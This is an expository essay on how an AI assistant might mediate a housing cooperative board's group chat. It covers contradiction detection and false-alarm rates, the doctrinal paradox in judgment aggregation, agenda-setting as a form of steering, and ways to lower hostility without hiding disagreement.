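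He and colleagues also wrote a conversation in which three engineers trace a system failure. The same model scored 0.85 on it overall but 0.74 on the four turns where a claim's status changed or somebody raised a new possibility. Showing the model the current record as it went along raised its score on those turns to 0.83. These turns matter most, because if the model misses a revision, the record still lists a withdrawn claim as current.

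Two invented conversations are weak evidence, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The scores also cover only the sorting of messages, not whether the interpreter linked each claim to the right premises. The engine's guarantees hold only if those links are right. If the interpreter never links Dita's vote to the wet insulation, the search will always miss that connection.

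Some evidence comes from longer conversations that were not written for this method. On questions that depended on something a speaker had later revised, five models scored an average of 0.249 out of 1 with the record and 0.202 with a search of the conversation. Where nothing had changed, the scores were almost the same, at 0.347 with the record and 0.353 with the search. The record seems to help when people revise what they said, but the scores are low with both methods.

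Newer models still have trouble keeping track of what is unresolved. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol which promises and problems were still open at a given point in 30 project histories.

| What the model had to work with | F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The best search system | 23.1 |
| The whole history | 50.2 |
| Exactly the relevant documents | 67.2 |
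| Those documents and a correct record of the project's state | 78.1 |

A record helped only when it was correct, but then it helped even if the model already had the right documents. A memory system that built its own record of changing facts scored only 10.2, largely because it failed to retrieve the relevant messages.

Ding and colleagues also track what each person has had a chance to see. Someone who saw a colleague make a promise but didn't see the colleague keep it has an outdated view. Emre posts once a week and may not have read Friday's messages. If he writes on Saturday that Dita wants insulation, the assistant should tell him what has changed instead of questioning his consistency.

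### Finding contradictions in a chat

Models can detect contradictions much more accurately when they are given the full dialogue. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) used 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier turn and 250 in which nobody does. The system first breaks each message into separate claims. "My brother lives out of town" and "my brother lives in the city" could both be true if the speaker has two brothers, but the rest of the dialogue rules that out. Adding the full dialogue to the check raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 72.7 to 82.0 out of 100, and GPT-5's from 24.9 to 86.1.

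GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 89.1, when it judged the whole dialogue without the intermediate steps. A list of earlier claims made little difference to GPT-5 but helped weaker models considerably. For a chat as short as the board's, it makes sense to give a strong model the whole chat and ask it directly. The record is more useful for tracing withdrawn premises and letting members check the assistant's work.

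The assistant does have to ask the model directly about contradictions. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two conflicting roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models mentioned a conflict in 96% of answers. When they carried out ordinary tasks in those roles, half of their answers never mentioned it, and many favoured one side without saying so. A model that writes the board's recap may likewise fail to mention the problem with Emre's sum, even if it could spot it when asked.

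The check also has to distinguish revisions from contradictions. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) gives the example of a user who sets a coffee brand's slogan to "Fueling your day" and later asks to change it to "Relax and unwind". A simple comparison would report a contradiction. Their program classifies the request as a revision and excludes the old slogan from the comparison without deleting it. It also doesn't compare assertions with advice or hypotheticals. For example, Chen could write "if we did the roof, we'd have to put the insulation off" without supporting the roof.

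For each contradiction, the program shows both statements and the rule that flagged them, which gives the speaker something specific to answer. However, Shil and Samui tested the rules on only six conversations, all designed around those rules. They note that the program may miss contradictions that depend on background knowledge, and they list misread revisions among its errors. People talking to a chatbot say "please change that", but Dita might only write "ok, the wet insulation thing settles it for me", and the assistant has to recognise that as a revision too.

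### When the assistant forgets its own record

An assistant can keep a perfect record and still write something that conflicts with it. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 816 scheduling, seating and logic problems in which each turn added new conditions. A program checked separately whether the recorded conditions were consistent with one another and whether the model's answer respected them.

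When a check failed, the model got an explanation of the problem and up to two more tries. Of the errors that remained, 98% to 100% were drift, meaning that the recorded conditions were consistent with each other but the answer broke one of them. Checking only the record would have missed these errors. For example, the assistant might confirm that someone is unavailable on Tuesday and then schedule them for that day.

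These percentages are weak evidence of how people argue, because Kawada built every problem with compatible conditions, and a contradiction could arise only if the model recorded a condition wrongly. They are, however, a reason to check the assistant's own messages. Before the assistant posts a recap, a separate check should compare the draft with the record and treat the draft as wrong if it omits a recorded condition, such as Emre's.

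### Why most flags can be wrong

Contradictions are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose each member of a five-person group makes 13 statements in a week. That gives 78 pairs of statements per person, or 390 in total. If 8 of those pairs are contradictions, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs, it will produce about 7 correct flags and 19 false alarms.

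- It catches 0.90 × 8 ≈ 7 contradictions.
- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 392 ≈ 20 harmless pairs.
- About 7 of its 27 flags are right, or 27%.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags about 4 pairs, and 7 of its 11 flags are correct. Reducing false alarms matters far more here than catching the last contradiction, because even if the detector found every contradiction, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean only 8 of its 28 flags were correct.

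Contradictions may be rarer than eight in 400 pairs. When Lewis and colleagues had people label 888 claims from conversations with AI systems, only 8 were contradictions, even though the researchers deliberately included some conversations that seemed to contain them. A false-alarm rate of 5% isn't pessimistic. The published scores imply that GPT-5, judging whole dialogues, wrongly flagged about 20 of the 250 clean ones, or 8%. Each dialogue contains many pairs, so its rate per pair was presumably lower. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly flagged nearly nine in ten clean dialogues.

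People who say more would also get disproportionately more false alarms, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of statements. If Ben makes 20 statements and Emre makes 4, Ben has 190 pairs and Emre has 6. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Ben can expect nine or ten false alarms and Emre probably none. Ben would look far less consistent even though the assistant applied the same threshold to both, and this would weaken the case for the lift.

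The board can avoid much of this by checking only the confirmed entries in the recap. If each entry contains five statements, there are 10 pairs to compare per member and 50 across the board. At a 5% error rate, that would produce two or three false alarms. Old positions drop out of the check as soon as members revise them. The assistant will miss contradictions in passing remarks, but the board won't base a £60,000 decision on those.

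### Raising a flag

Even then, some flags will be wrong, so the wording should do little harm if the assistant is mistaken. A private message to Emre might read:

> On Monday you wrote, "I'd go for the roof, as long as we keep £10,000 back." The roof costs £55,000 and the fund is £60,000, which would leave £5,000. What would you like the board to record as your position?

The message follows four rules.

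- Quote the statements and say when the person made them. Emre can then see whether the assistant has misread him.
- Ask a question. "You contradicted yourself" would be insulting if true and worse if false. The question shouldn't suggest an answer either. "Would you accept £5,000?" would push him towards the roof.
- Go to the speaker first. Emre knows what he meant, so he can dismiss a false alarm before anyone else sees it. If he hasn't answered by the time of the vote, the assistant should put the same question to the whole board, because his support depends on the answer.
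- Apply the same threshold to every side. If Chen writes that insulation would pay for itself in five years, the assistant should check that too. Savings of £150 for each of 24 flats come to £3,600 a year, so £40,000 would take about 11 years to recover.

The third rule requires amending the assistant's role specification to allow these private questions. The board could approve a fixed template for them, with blanks for the quotations and the sums.

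A withdrawn premise is different, because nobody has been inconsistent and the news concerns everyone. The assistant can write to the whole board that the surveyor has corrected the two-winter estimate, which was one reason for Sunday's decision, and that any member can ask to reopen the decision. It should do this whichever option won, because reopening only the decisions it expected to change would be steering.

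When a discussion drifts from its original question, that also concerns the whole group. If the board set out to choose a project and is now discussing fines for late payment, the assistant can point this out and ask which the members want to settle first. They may decide that late payment is the real problem, and they are entitled to change the question.

### The cost of changing one's mind

A serious objection is that a commitment record can give members a reason to stick to whatever they said first. Ben repeats the same argument every day and never triggers a question, while Dita listens, reconsiders and ends up with two positions under her name. If members notice this and stop changing their minds, the option that was ahead on Monday benefits, and the assistant will have steered the board without writing anything about the roof. None of these studies showed a commitment record to a real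 group, so they can't establish how strong the effect is.

The objection applies most clearly to revisions, which the assistant should never question. The recap can show only Dita's current position and her reason for it, with her earlier view behind a link. After the vote, the board can keep the decision, its premises and the dissents, and delete the rest of the record, since nobody needs a searchable list of Dita's past views.

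Questions like the one to Emre are easier to defend, because they give him the chance to change his mind before the vote.

Drift is the difficult case. When Ben goes from "first" to "next year", he may be tentatively moving towards a deal. If the assistant asks him in front of the others whether he has given up on the lift, he may well return to his original demand. But if it quietly changes his entry to say he would accept the roof now and the lift next year, it attributes to him a position he hasn't taken. The assistant should leave the entry as it is until just before the board votes, then ask Ben privately to confirm it, as it does with everyone else.

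## When consistent members produce an inconsistent group decision

A commitment record can show that every member is consistent while the group contradicts itself. Suppose the cooperative also owns a laundry block with an ageing roof that has not leaked yet. The board agrees to repair the roof now if it will leak within two years and the reserve can cover the repair, and otherwise to wait. Each member judges whether both conditions hold and applies the rule.

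| | Will it leak within two years? | Can the reserve pay? | Repair now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen | Yes | No | No |
| Dita | No | Yes | No |
| Emre | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 |

Every member follows the rule, but the majority decisions together break it. Ana, Ben and Chen form the majority on the leak, while Ana, Ben and Dita form the majority on the money. Only Ana and Ben are in both majorities, and two votes out of five are not enough to pass a decision.

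Whether the decision is inconsistent depends on the wording of the rule. If the board had agreed only not to repair the roof unless both conditions held, it could accept that both held and still vote against the repair without contradicting itself. The assistant should therefore confirm the rule with the members before it reports an inconsistency.

Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces similar observations back to 1837. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) gives a real example, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide several questions, including whether a confession was coerced. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons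 from shared premises.

This kind of inconsistency is probably uncommon. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) write that in most court cases the judges' method of voting does not affect the outcome. If five people answered the board's two questions by tossing coins, the dilemma would arise about 15% of the time, but real opinions are not random. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, show that as groups grow, the chance can shrink towards zero or stay substantial, depending on how opinions are distributed. They also note that data from real decisions are scarce.

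### Why no summary can remove it

A better voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, consider procedures that turn members' answers into answers for the group, and ask for four things:

- The procedure works whatever the members think, provided each member is consistent and answers every question. (Universal domain)
- It gives nobody's answers special weight. (Anonymity)
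- It treats all statements alike. The group's answer on each depends only on the members' answers on that statement, and the same rule applies to all of them. (Systematicity)
- The group's answers are rational. It takes a side on every statement, never accepts both a statement and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

"Aggregating Sets of Judgments: An Impossibility Result" (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that no procedure can meet all four of these conditions when a group of two or more people judges two separate statements and whether both are true: accept any consistent set of judgments from each member, treat all members equally, decide every statement by the same rule using only members' judgments on that statement, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

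For five people, the proof uses the same pattern of answers as the board's. Three statements have three supporters each: "the roof will leak", "the reserve can pay" and "those two are not both true". A procedure that treats all people alike and all statements alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting the third means accepting that the first two are both true, but the procedure has just rejected them. The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it rules out every procedure of this kind.

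It also applies to summaries. When an assistant writes a single set of views for "the board", it is using some procedure to combine five people's answers. If the combined set is consistent and complete, the assistant has either overruled a majority on some question or given some person or question extra weight. For example, "The board expects a leak but cannot afford the repair" is coherent, but three of the five members think the reserve can cover the repair. Because models tend to produce one coherent story, an assistant may well write such a sentence without any sign that something is wrong.

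Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit call it somewhat more controversial than the others. A group might reasonably treat evidence differently from the decision it supports. But relaxing systematicity only to allow different rules for different statements doesn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and List later showed that if the group's answer on each statement still depends only on members' answers to that statement, and the group accepts unanimous views, the only rational procedure left is to let one person dictate everything. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that conditions like these do not naturally describe real groups. They may be right, but a designer still has to decide which condition to give up.

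### Two votes, opposite decisions

Under premise-based voting, the board votes on the leak and the money, applies the rule to the results, and repairs the roof. Under conclusion-based voting, each member applies the rule privately, the board votes only on the repair, and it decides to wait. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so an assistant that opens one poll instead of the other determines the decision without recommending anything.

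Premise-based voting can even impose a decision that everyone opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition passes 2 to 1.

Conclusion-based voting avoids this but leaves the group without a position on the premises, as *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out. If the households ask why the board is waiting, the board cannot say that the roof is sound or that money is short, because a majority rejects each explanation.

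The two voting methods favour different outcomes even before anyone has given an opinion. As *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) explains, when a rule joins its conditions with "and", anything that passes a vote on the conclusion also passes a vote on the premises. The reverse is not true, so premise-based voting favours the repair. If the rule joined its conditions with "or", premise-based voting would favour waiting.

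The result can also depend on which premises the group votes on, a problem that Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open in *Democracy and Argument*. Suppose that on a board of five, Ana and Ben expect the laundry roof to leak because the felt is failing, Chen expects a leak because of the gutter, and the other two expect no leak. A direct vote would predict a leak, 3 to 2. If the assistant polls each cause separately, the board would reject the felt 3 to 2 and the gutter 4 to 1, and conclude that the roof won't leak. Splitting the question reverses the decision here, even though it can look like helpful preparation.

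### The order of questions

Groups often take questions one at a time and treat earlier answers as settled. In the laundry roof case, the majority answers to any two questions determine the third, so the group doesn't vote on whichever question comes last.

| Question left until last | What the board has already decided | What the rule then forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The roof will leak, and the reserve can pay | Repair, which three members oppose | Repair |
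| Reserve | The roof will leak, and the board will not repair it now | The reserve cannot pay, though three members say it can | Wait |
| Leak | The reserve can pay, and the board will not repair the roof now | The roof will not leak, though three members say it will | Wait |

Belief merging, which looks for the picture closest to everyone's answers, leaves these three outcomes tied.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) gives a larger example. Three ministers agree that the government cannot raise spending on all three of education, health and defence without raising taxes. Each spending increase has the support of two ministers, and all three ministers oppose a tax rise. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a rise, approve more money for education and health, and then have to refuse it for defence. If they vote on taxes last, they approve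 all three increases and must accept a tax rise that none of them wants.

Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the result without changing anyone's mind. Members can exploit the order too. In List's example, a minister who cares most about defence can vote against health spending she supports, to leave room for defence later. On the board, Chen expects a leak but opposes the repair. If the board votes on the premises, Chen can block the repair by falsely saying that the roof won't leak. Dita can block it by falsely saying that the reserve can't cover it. List proves that under majority voting, members can gain from this kind of dishonesty only if a different order would have changed the outcome.

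An assistant that asks "First, do we think it will leak?" is starting to set the order in which the group takes the questions. It is safer to put all three questions in one poll and hide the answers until everyone has replied.

### Relaxing a condition

A group can also require more than a simple majority. List and Pettit report that with three linked questions, a threshold above two thirds guarantees consistency. If each of three statements has more than two-thirds support, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one person accepts all three. That person is consistent, so the statements must be compatible.

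For the board, this means four votes out of five. None of the majority answers on the laundry roof reaches that, so the board would have no position on the leak, the money or the repair. List and Pettit warn that such groups can end up in "a state of suspended animation". This also favours Chen, Dita and Emre, who don't want the roof repaired, because it stays unrepaired unless the board decides otherwise.

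Another option is to let one person decide, perhaps only when the majority answers conflict. The board could give its chair this power and allow members to appeal. It should not give this power to the assistant, which has no vote.

More discussion might also help, because the conflict would disappear if either Chen or Dita changed one answer. For example, the repair would pass both ways if Chen decided that the reserve could pay, and fail both ways if Chen decided instead that the roof would not leak. More generally, majority answers cannot conflict if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end. The group's answers then match those of the person in the middle. The board cannot form such a row now, because Chen and Dita would both need the middle place.

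It would therefore make sense to ask a surveyor about the roof or check the accounts. The assistant should share the findings with all five members, because lobbying Chen or Dita alone would be steering. List and Pettit also doubt that discussion reliably brings people's views together.

### Does voting on the premises give better decisions?

Supporters of premise-based voting say that it lets others see and challenge the group's reasons. If the board announces that it expects a leak and can afford the repair, a household with a better quote or a recent inspection knows what to dispute. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, nevertheless finds the ideal of deliberative democracy ambiguous between the two procedures. Members could debate the premises together and then vote on the conclusion.

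The other argument is about accuracy. Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that each question has a right answer, that every member has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, and that answers are independent across members and questions. Premise-based voting is then always more likely to reach the right decision for the right reasons. It is usually, but not always, more likely to reach the right decision regardless of the reasons. Their formulas give the following percentages for a board of five when each condition is as likely to be true as false.

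| Chance that a member answers a question correctly | Right decision, premises | Right decision, conclusion | Right for the right reasons, premises | Right for the right reasons, conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 76% | 47% | 25% |
| 70% | 85% | 84% | 70% | 48% |
| 80% | 94% | 92% | 89% | 75% |

Conclusion-based voting can be the more accurate method because members' mistakes sometimes cancel out. Suppose the roof will leak but the reserve is too small to cover the repair. A member who gets both facts wrong still votes against the repair, which is the right decision. Such accidents matter more when there are few voters, when those voters are often wrong, and when the conditions are so strict that "no" is usually right.

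These are averages over all the ways a vote could go, but the board's votes on the laundry roof each split 3 to 2. Under the same assumptions, a 3 to 2 majority is only as reliable as one member, because two votes on each side cancel out. If members are right 60% of the time, the chance that both conditions hold is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the board should wait. Repairing becomes the better choice only if members are right more than about 71% of the time.

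The accuracy argument for voting on premises is weaker for the board than for a panel of experts judging separate matters of fact. Nobody knows how often board members are right about roofs, and their errors are probably not independent, since they would all read the same surveyor's report. Whether the reserve "can pay" also depends partly on how much risk they are willing to take, and there may be no right answer to that. The better reason for the board to vote on premises is that it may owe the households an explanation.

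### Leaving the choice to the board

The assistant can detect the dilemma with an ordinary program that takes the majority answer to each question and checks it against the agreed rule. It could then write to all five members:

> Three of the five members say the laundry roof will leak within two years, and three say the reserve can pay for the repair. The board's rule is to repair the roof now if both are true and otherwise wait. But three members oppose repairing it now, so the majority's answers conflict even though no member has been inconsistent. A vote on the two conditions would lead to repairing the roof, while a vote on the repair itself would lead to waiting. Which vote should count, or should the board check the facts first?

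The full table belongs underneath, so members can check the claim for themselves.

Kornhauser and Sager recommend something similar for courts in *The One and the Many* (1993). They argue that neither method is always better, and that judges should discuss which one suits the case and then hold a "metavote" on it. In practice, judges seem to have worried less about the choice. Rogers, a legal scholar who criticises the proposal, found that US Supreme Court justices overwhelmingly vote for the outcome their own reasoning implies.

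On the board, a metavote held after the poll would probably repeat the vote on the repair. Ana and Ben know that voting on the conditions gets the roof repaired, and the other three know that voting directly on the repair would reject it. If everyone picks the procedure that gives the result they want, conclusion-based voting wins 3 to 2.

When the board adopts the rule, before anyone has answered the questions, it should therefore choose which votes will decide the outcome. The assistant can ask then: "If the votes on the conditions and the vote on the repair give different results, which should count?" Someone who already wants the repair could still guess that voting on the conditions will help. A standing policy for all decisions of this kind is harder to exploit, because it will also cover rules with "or", where voting on the conditions can make approval less likely.

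## Lowering hostility without hiding disagreement

On Wednesday, Ben replied to Chen's spreadsheet with "You'd keep Mrs Hall prisoner up there to save a few quid on gas". He was unfair to Chen, who had only written about heating costs, but he also described Mrs Hall's situation more vividly than anyone else had. An assistant that only tries to make the chat more pleasant is likely to remove both the unfairness and the description.

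Hostility is directed at a person, through insults, contempt or accusations of bad motives. It differs from strong feeling about the issue, which is anger, fear or urgency about what will happen. Ben's sentence contains both. With "You'd keep", he accuses Chen of being willing to shut a neighbour in to save money, and with "prisoner" he describes what a broken lift does to someone who cannot manage the stairs.

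The assistant should keep strong feeling in because it helps the group see what is at stake. The board can look up the price of a lift, but not how bad it is to be stuck on the fourth floor, and Ben's anger suggests he thinks it is much worse than an inconvenience. But Ben may be exaggerating, and Emre, who never raises his voice, may have just as much to lose from an emergency levy. The assistant should therefore let the others judge the feeling for themselves, alongside the poll of how strongly each member feels.

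Tone is a poor guide to content. *Beyond Hate* (2026) labels memes separately for uncivil tone and intolerant content. In the original dataset, 10% of the memes with a civil tone were labelled "hateful", while 40% of the vulgar ones were not. According to *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), generative AI has made online political discussion more civil but more polarised. A calmer chat is therefore not evidence that the board is closer to agreeing.

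Some personal criticism is also relevant to the decision. Suppose one of the leaking flats were Ana's, and Ben wrote, "You only want the roof because it's your ceiling." The comment is hostile, but it raises a possible conflict of interest that the board should know about. The assistant could suggest "Ana, one of the leaking flats is yours. Is that why you want the roof?", which keeps the allegation but puts it as a question Ana can answer.

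### Before the discussion: guided reflection

An assistant can prepare people for a disagreement before anyone is angry. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people in the US discuss a disputed policy, such as live facial recognition by the police, in 391 groups of three. For seven minutes beforehand, some talked to an AI that asked what they thought, what they knew as opposed to assumed, and how an opponent might reason, while others answered similar questions alone in writing and the rest watched an unrelated video.

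A language model then scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which measures how well people give reasons, respect counterarguments and try to reach consensus. Groups that had reflected with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group, compared with an expected 50% if the AI made no difference. The benefit over the video was larger (0.38) in groups with people on both sides, and was not detectable in groups where nobody disagreed.

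These scores measure the quality of a discussion, not its hostility. The increase in respect for counterarguments, taken separately, could have been due to chance. The same model, Google's Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the transcripts, so it may have given higher scores to habits it had encouraged. Li and colleagues did check its scores against another model's and, for 108 messages, against people's.

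A questionnaire would be cheaper, but people who reflected alone did not have better discussions, and their positions became slightly more extreme than those of people who watched the video.

Guided reflection also changes some minds before the group meets. After talking to the AI, 30.1% of people changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4% after the video. By the end of the discussion, the average size and direction of the changes were about the same in all conditions. Still, one person's switch can decide a vote on a board of five. The role specification also forbids private messages about the options. If the board wants guided reflection, it should make an explicit exception, publish the prompt and hold the sessions before anyone has posted a position.

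### Before sending: a suggested rewording

An assistant can also suggest different wording while a message is still a draft. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test from October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. The study recruited 1,574 people and paired each with someone who disagreed with them about US gun laws. In some pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. On every second turn, it offered three versions of their message: one that restated the partner's point, one that acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one that was simply more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

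People whose partners had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to listen to and respect their political opponents. Those who received suggestions did not find the conversation any better, although their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount. Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effect nearly three months later.

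Views on gun policy moved slightly in all the conversations, but no more with the AI than without it. This is encouraging for a mediator, because people felt better understood and the suggestions did not push them towards either side. However, the pairs did not have to decide anything. On the board, a rewording could affect the result without changing anyone's opinion of lifts, by making Ben's refusal look negotiable. The study's check that suggestions preserved content would have missed this because it only compared topics, and a message demanding background checks has the same topic as one opposing them.

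There seems to be no direct replication, but later work has tested similar tools. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) studied 711 people who discussed political topics in groups of three or four and could change groups between rounds. When GPT-4o's suggestions took account of the other members' views, messages were more positive and less toxic than without AI. Even the messages people wrote themselves were more positive.

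The neighbourhood network Nextdoor (2024) encourages users to reword potentially harmful comments by showing them a reminder before they post. By the company's figures for 2023, 36% of people who saw a reminder edited or withheld their comment, and 26% of those who saw an AI-written version adopted it. Exposure to the reminders reduced rule-breaking content by 15%. None of these figures measures whether the edited comments still made the writer's point.

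For Ben's message, a good suggestion would be:

> Insulation would keep Mrs Hall prisoner up there to save a few quid on gas.

And a bad one:

> Thanks for the figures, Chen. I do have some concerns about accessibility, which I hope we can weigh alongside the savings.

The good version replaces "You'd" with "Insulation would", so Ben attacks the option instead of Chen but is just as angry. The bad version is more polite, but it leaves out Mrs Hall and Ben's judgement that the savings aren't worth it. It also thanks Chen on Ben's behalf and suggests that Ben might accept insulation.

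Only the writer should see a suggestion, and ignoring it should have no consequences. OurFamilyWizard, a messaging app for separated parents, works this way. But the assistant has to read a draft before it can reword it, and members may not want it to read everything they type. The board could instead have a button to request a rewording, although Ben is least likely to press it when he is angry.

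### After an outburst

If Ben has already sent the message, the assistant can restate his objection without the accusation:

> Ben objects to insulation because it would leave Mrs Hall trapped in her flat, and he thinks the gas savings are too small to justify that. Chen's message was about heating costs and did not mention Mrs Hall. Ben, is this a fair account of your objection?

This acknowledges Ben's point, corrects the impression of Chen and lets Ben correct the assistant. A bad restatement would be:

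> Feelings are running high on both sides. Let's remember that we all want what is best for the building.

The message refers to high feelings, but Chen only contributed a spreadsheet. It also leaves out Ben's objection, so he has reason to repeat it more loudly.

Responding early may help, because people adapt to the way others argue. *The key to better online debate* (King's College London, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 3,000 people in the UK and the US, in which a language model's way of arguing affected both the civility and the substance of the replies. The assistant's role specification doesn't currently allow restatements, so the board would need to add them.

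There is little evidence that an assistant can calm real people during an argument. Researchers have measured reduced hostility mostly in simulated users, which are language models playing angry people.

In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 Reddit threads containing flame wars, which are long exchanges of personal attacks. Language models wrote mediating messages, and another model continued the threads as the users might have. The researchers report that the simulated users became less toxic and used fewer exclamation marks, but were hardly less argumentative. However, the published results compare six mediating models only with one another, not with the same threads continued without a mediator, so they don't show how much of the calm was due to mediation. The models' messages were also much longer and harder to read than those of human mediators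 in an earlier dataset, and contained fewer questions.

*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested instructions based on Nonviolent Communication, a well-known method for resolving conflict. The method asks people to describe what happened without judging it, acknowledge feelings, identify needs and make requests without pressure. Simulated users complained to an assistant about someone else, and a judging model assessed whether they ended up more or less hostile. The table shows the results for one assistant model, Llama 3.1, with the most resistant simulated user.

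| Outcome of 500 conversations | Ordinary prompt | Nonviolent Communication prompt |
|---|---|---|
| More hostile | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| No change | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Less hostile | 24.4% | 26.6% |

Escalation fell in all nine combinations of assistant and simulated user, but with the most resistant user, the prompt mostly turned escalation into stalemate. The "resistance levels" were three different language models, and none of these simulated users had to face a neighbour the next day. The prompt may be worth trying, but there is no reason to expect the same 8-point drop on the board. Sun and colleagues also tested conversations between one user and an assistant, so their results don't cover disputes in which the person under attack is reading along.

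### Pausing, private contact and handing over

A pause gives people time to calm down, but it also gives the last word to whoever spoke just before it. If the assistant closes the chat immediately after Ben's message, his accusation goes unanswered. Chen should be able to reply first, or ask for the pause to start at once. If the pause comes shortly before a vote, the board should postpone the vote by the same length of time, so that the pause doesn't cut short the argument that most needs to be finished.

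Contacting Ben privately avoids a public reprimand. Under the board's rules, the assistant can use a template that everyone has approved: "This message seems to criticise a member personally. Would you like to rephrase it and keep your point?" It should also ask Chen privately if Chen wants to respond. It should not pass on Chen's complaint as its own, because in Lee and colleagues' experiment, relaying junior members' objections this way made them feel less safe.

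A private conversation is unlikely to change someone's long-term behaviour. *Taming toxic talk* (2026) describes an experiment with 893 people, run with seven large Reddit communities, in which researchers invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk to a chatbot. Many took part in good faith, and some expressed remorse, but over the following month their toxic behaviour did not differ significantly from that of a control group.

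The assistant should hand over to a human if somebody makes a threat, keeps attacking the same person or is afraid of another member. It has no access to what has happened between people outside the chat, and a message can be harmful without containing a rude word. *Post-Separation Parenting Apps in the Context of Family Violence* (Irving, 2024) studied 33 mothers who had experienced controlling, abusive or violent behaviour from the other parent through a parenting app. Some of these apps filter abusive language, and most keep a permanent record that lawyers and courts can use.

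Of the 33 mothers, 24 had benefited overall, and 10 of those said the app had reduced unwanted contact, especially offensive language. The other nine were worse off, and five of them said the other parent used the record to give a false impression. One mother received a warm Mother's Day message from an abusive former partner and believed the sender knew it would upset her. The message would have looked kind in court, and no tone filter would have caught it. The sample was small and left out mothers who had stopped using the apps, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

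The board should choose the person who would take over from the AI assistant before the discussion starts. Someone from outside the board is best, because all five members have a stake in the £60,000. That person needs to see the original messages, because a calm summary could hide the reason for the handover.

### Whose anger gets flagged

People with a grievance usually have more reason to be angry. Chen can argue politely for lower heating bills because nothing terrible happens to Chen if the board refuses, but Ben is speaking for someone who cannot get out. If the assistant asks for calm whenever a message sounds angry, it may mostly be asking the people with the most at stake, which critics call tone policing.

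Software can make a dispute worse by mistaking direct address for hostility. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined language models that label online comments as toxic. By the study's reference labels, toxicity falls slightly as a reply thread gets deeper, but the labels from two Claude models made it appear to rise. Rewording the comments that contained "you" removed 67% of this distortion for one model and 73% for the other. Telling one of the models that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the problem worse. In a chat between five neighbours, almost any direct reply might contain "you".

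Models may also give politeness more weight than group members do. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and people in India and the US what made comments on divisive topics constructive. GPT-4 cited politeness and balance more often than people did, while people emphasised logic and facts more.

Chen can still fairly expect not to be accused of imprisoning a neighbour, so the board should narrow the assistant's trigger rather than remove it. It can agree in advance on a few examples of personal attacks, including a polite one such as "Some of us care about more than our bank balance." Swearing at the lift should not count as one. The board can also check how many of the assistant's requests went to each member and how many were justified. Argyle's assistant avoided singling people out by offering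 suggestions at regular intervals whatever the tone, but more suggestions mean more chances to distort a message.

Treating attacker and target alike is the opposite mistake. If the assistant asks Ben and Chen equally to calm down, it gives Chen half the blame for being attacked. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues assume that a flame war has emotionally engaged people on both sides, and Sun and colleagues tell the assistant in their prompt that its role is "not to judge who is right". That is sensible advice on whether to buy a lift, but the assistant can stay neutral on the lift and still point out that Ben broke the board's rule on personal attacks.

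Pointing out Ben's attack may still weaken his case, since readers may remember the reprimand and forget about Mrs Hall. The assistant should therefore make the request privately where it can, and restate his objection whenever it mentions the attack in public.

### Relying on the assistant's words

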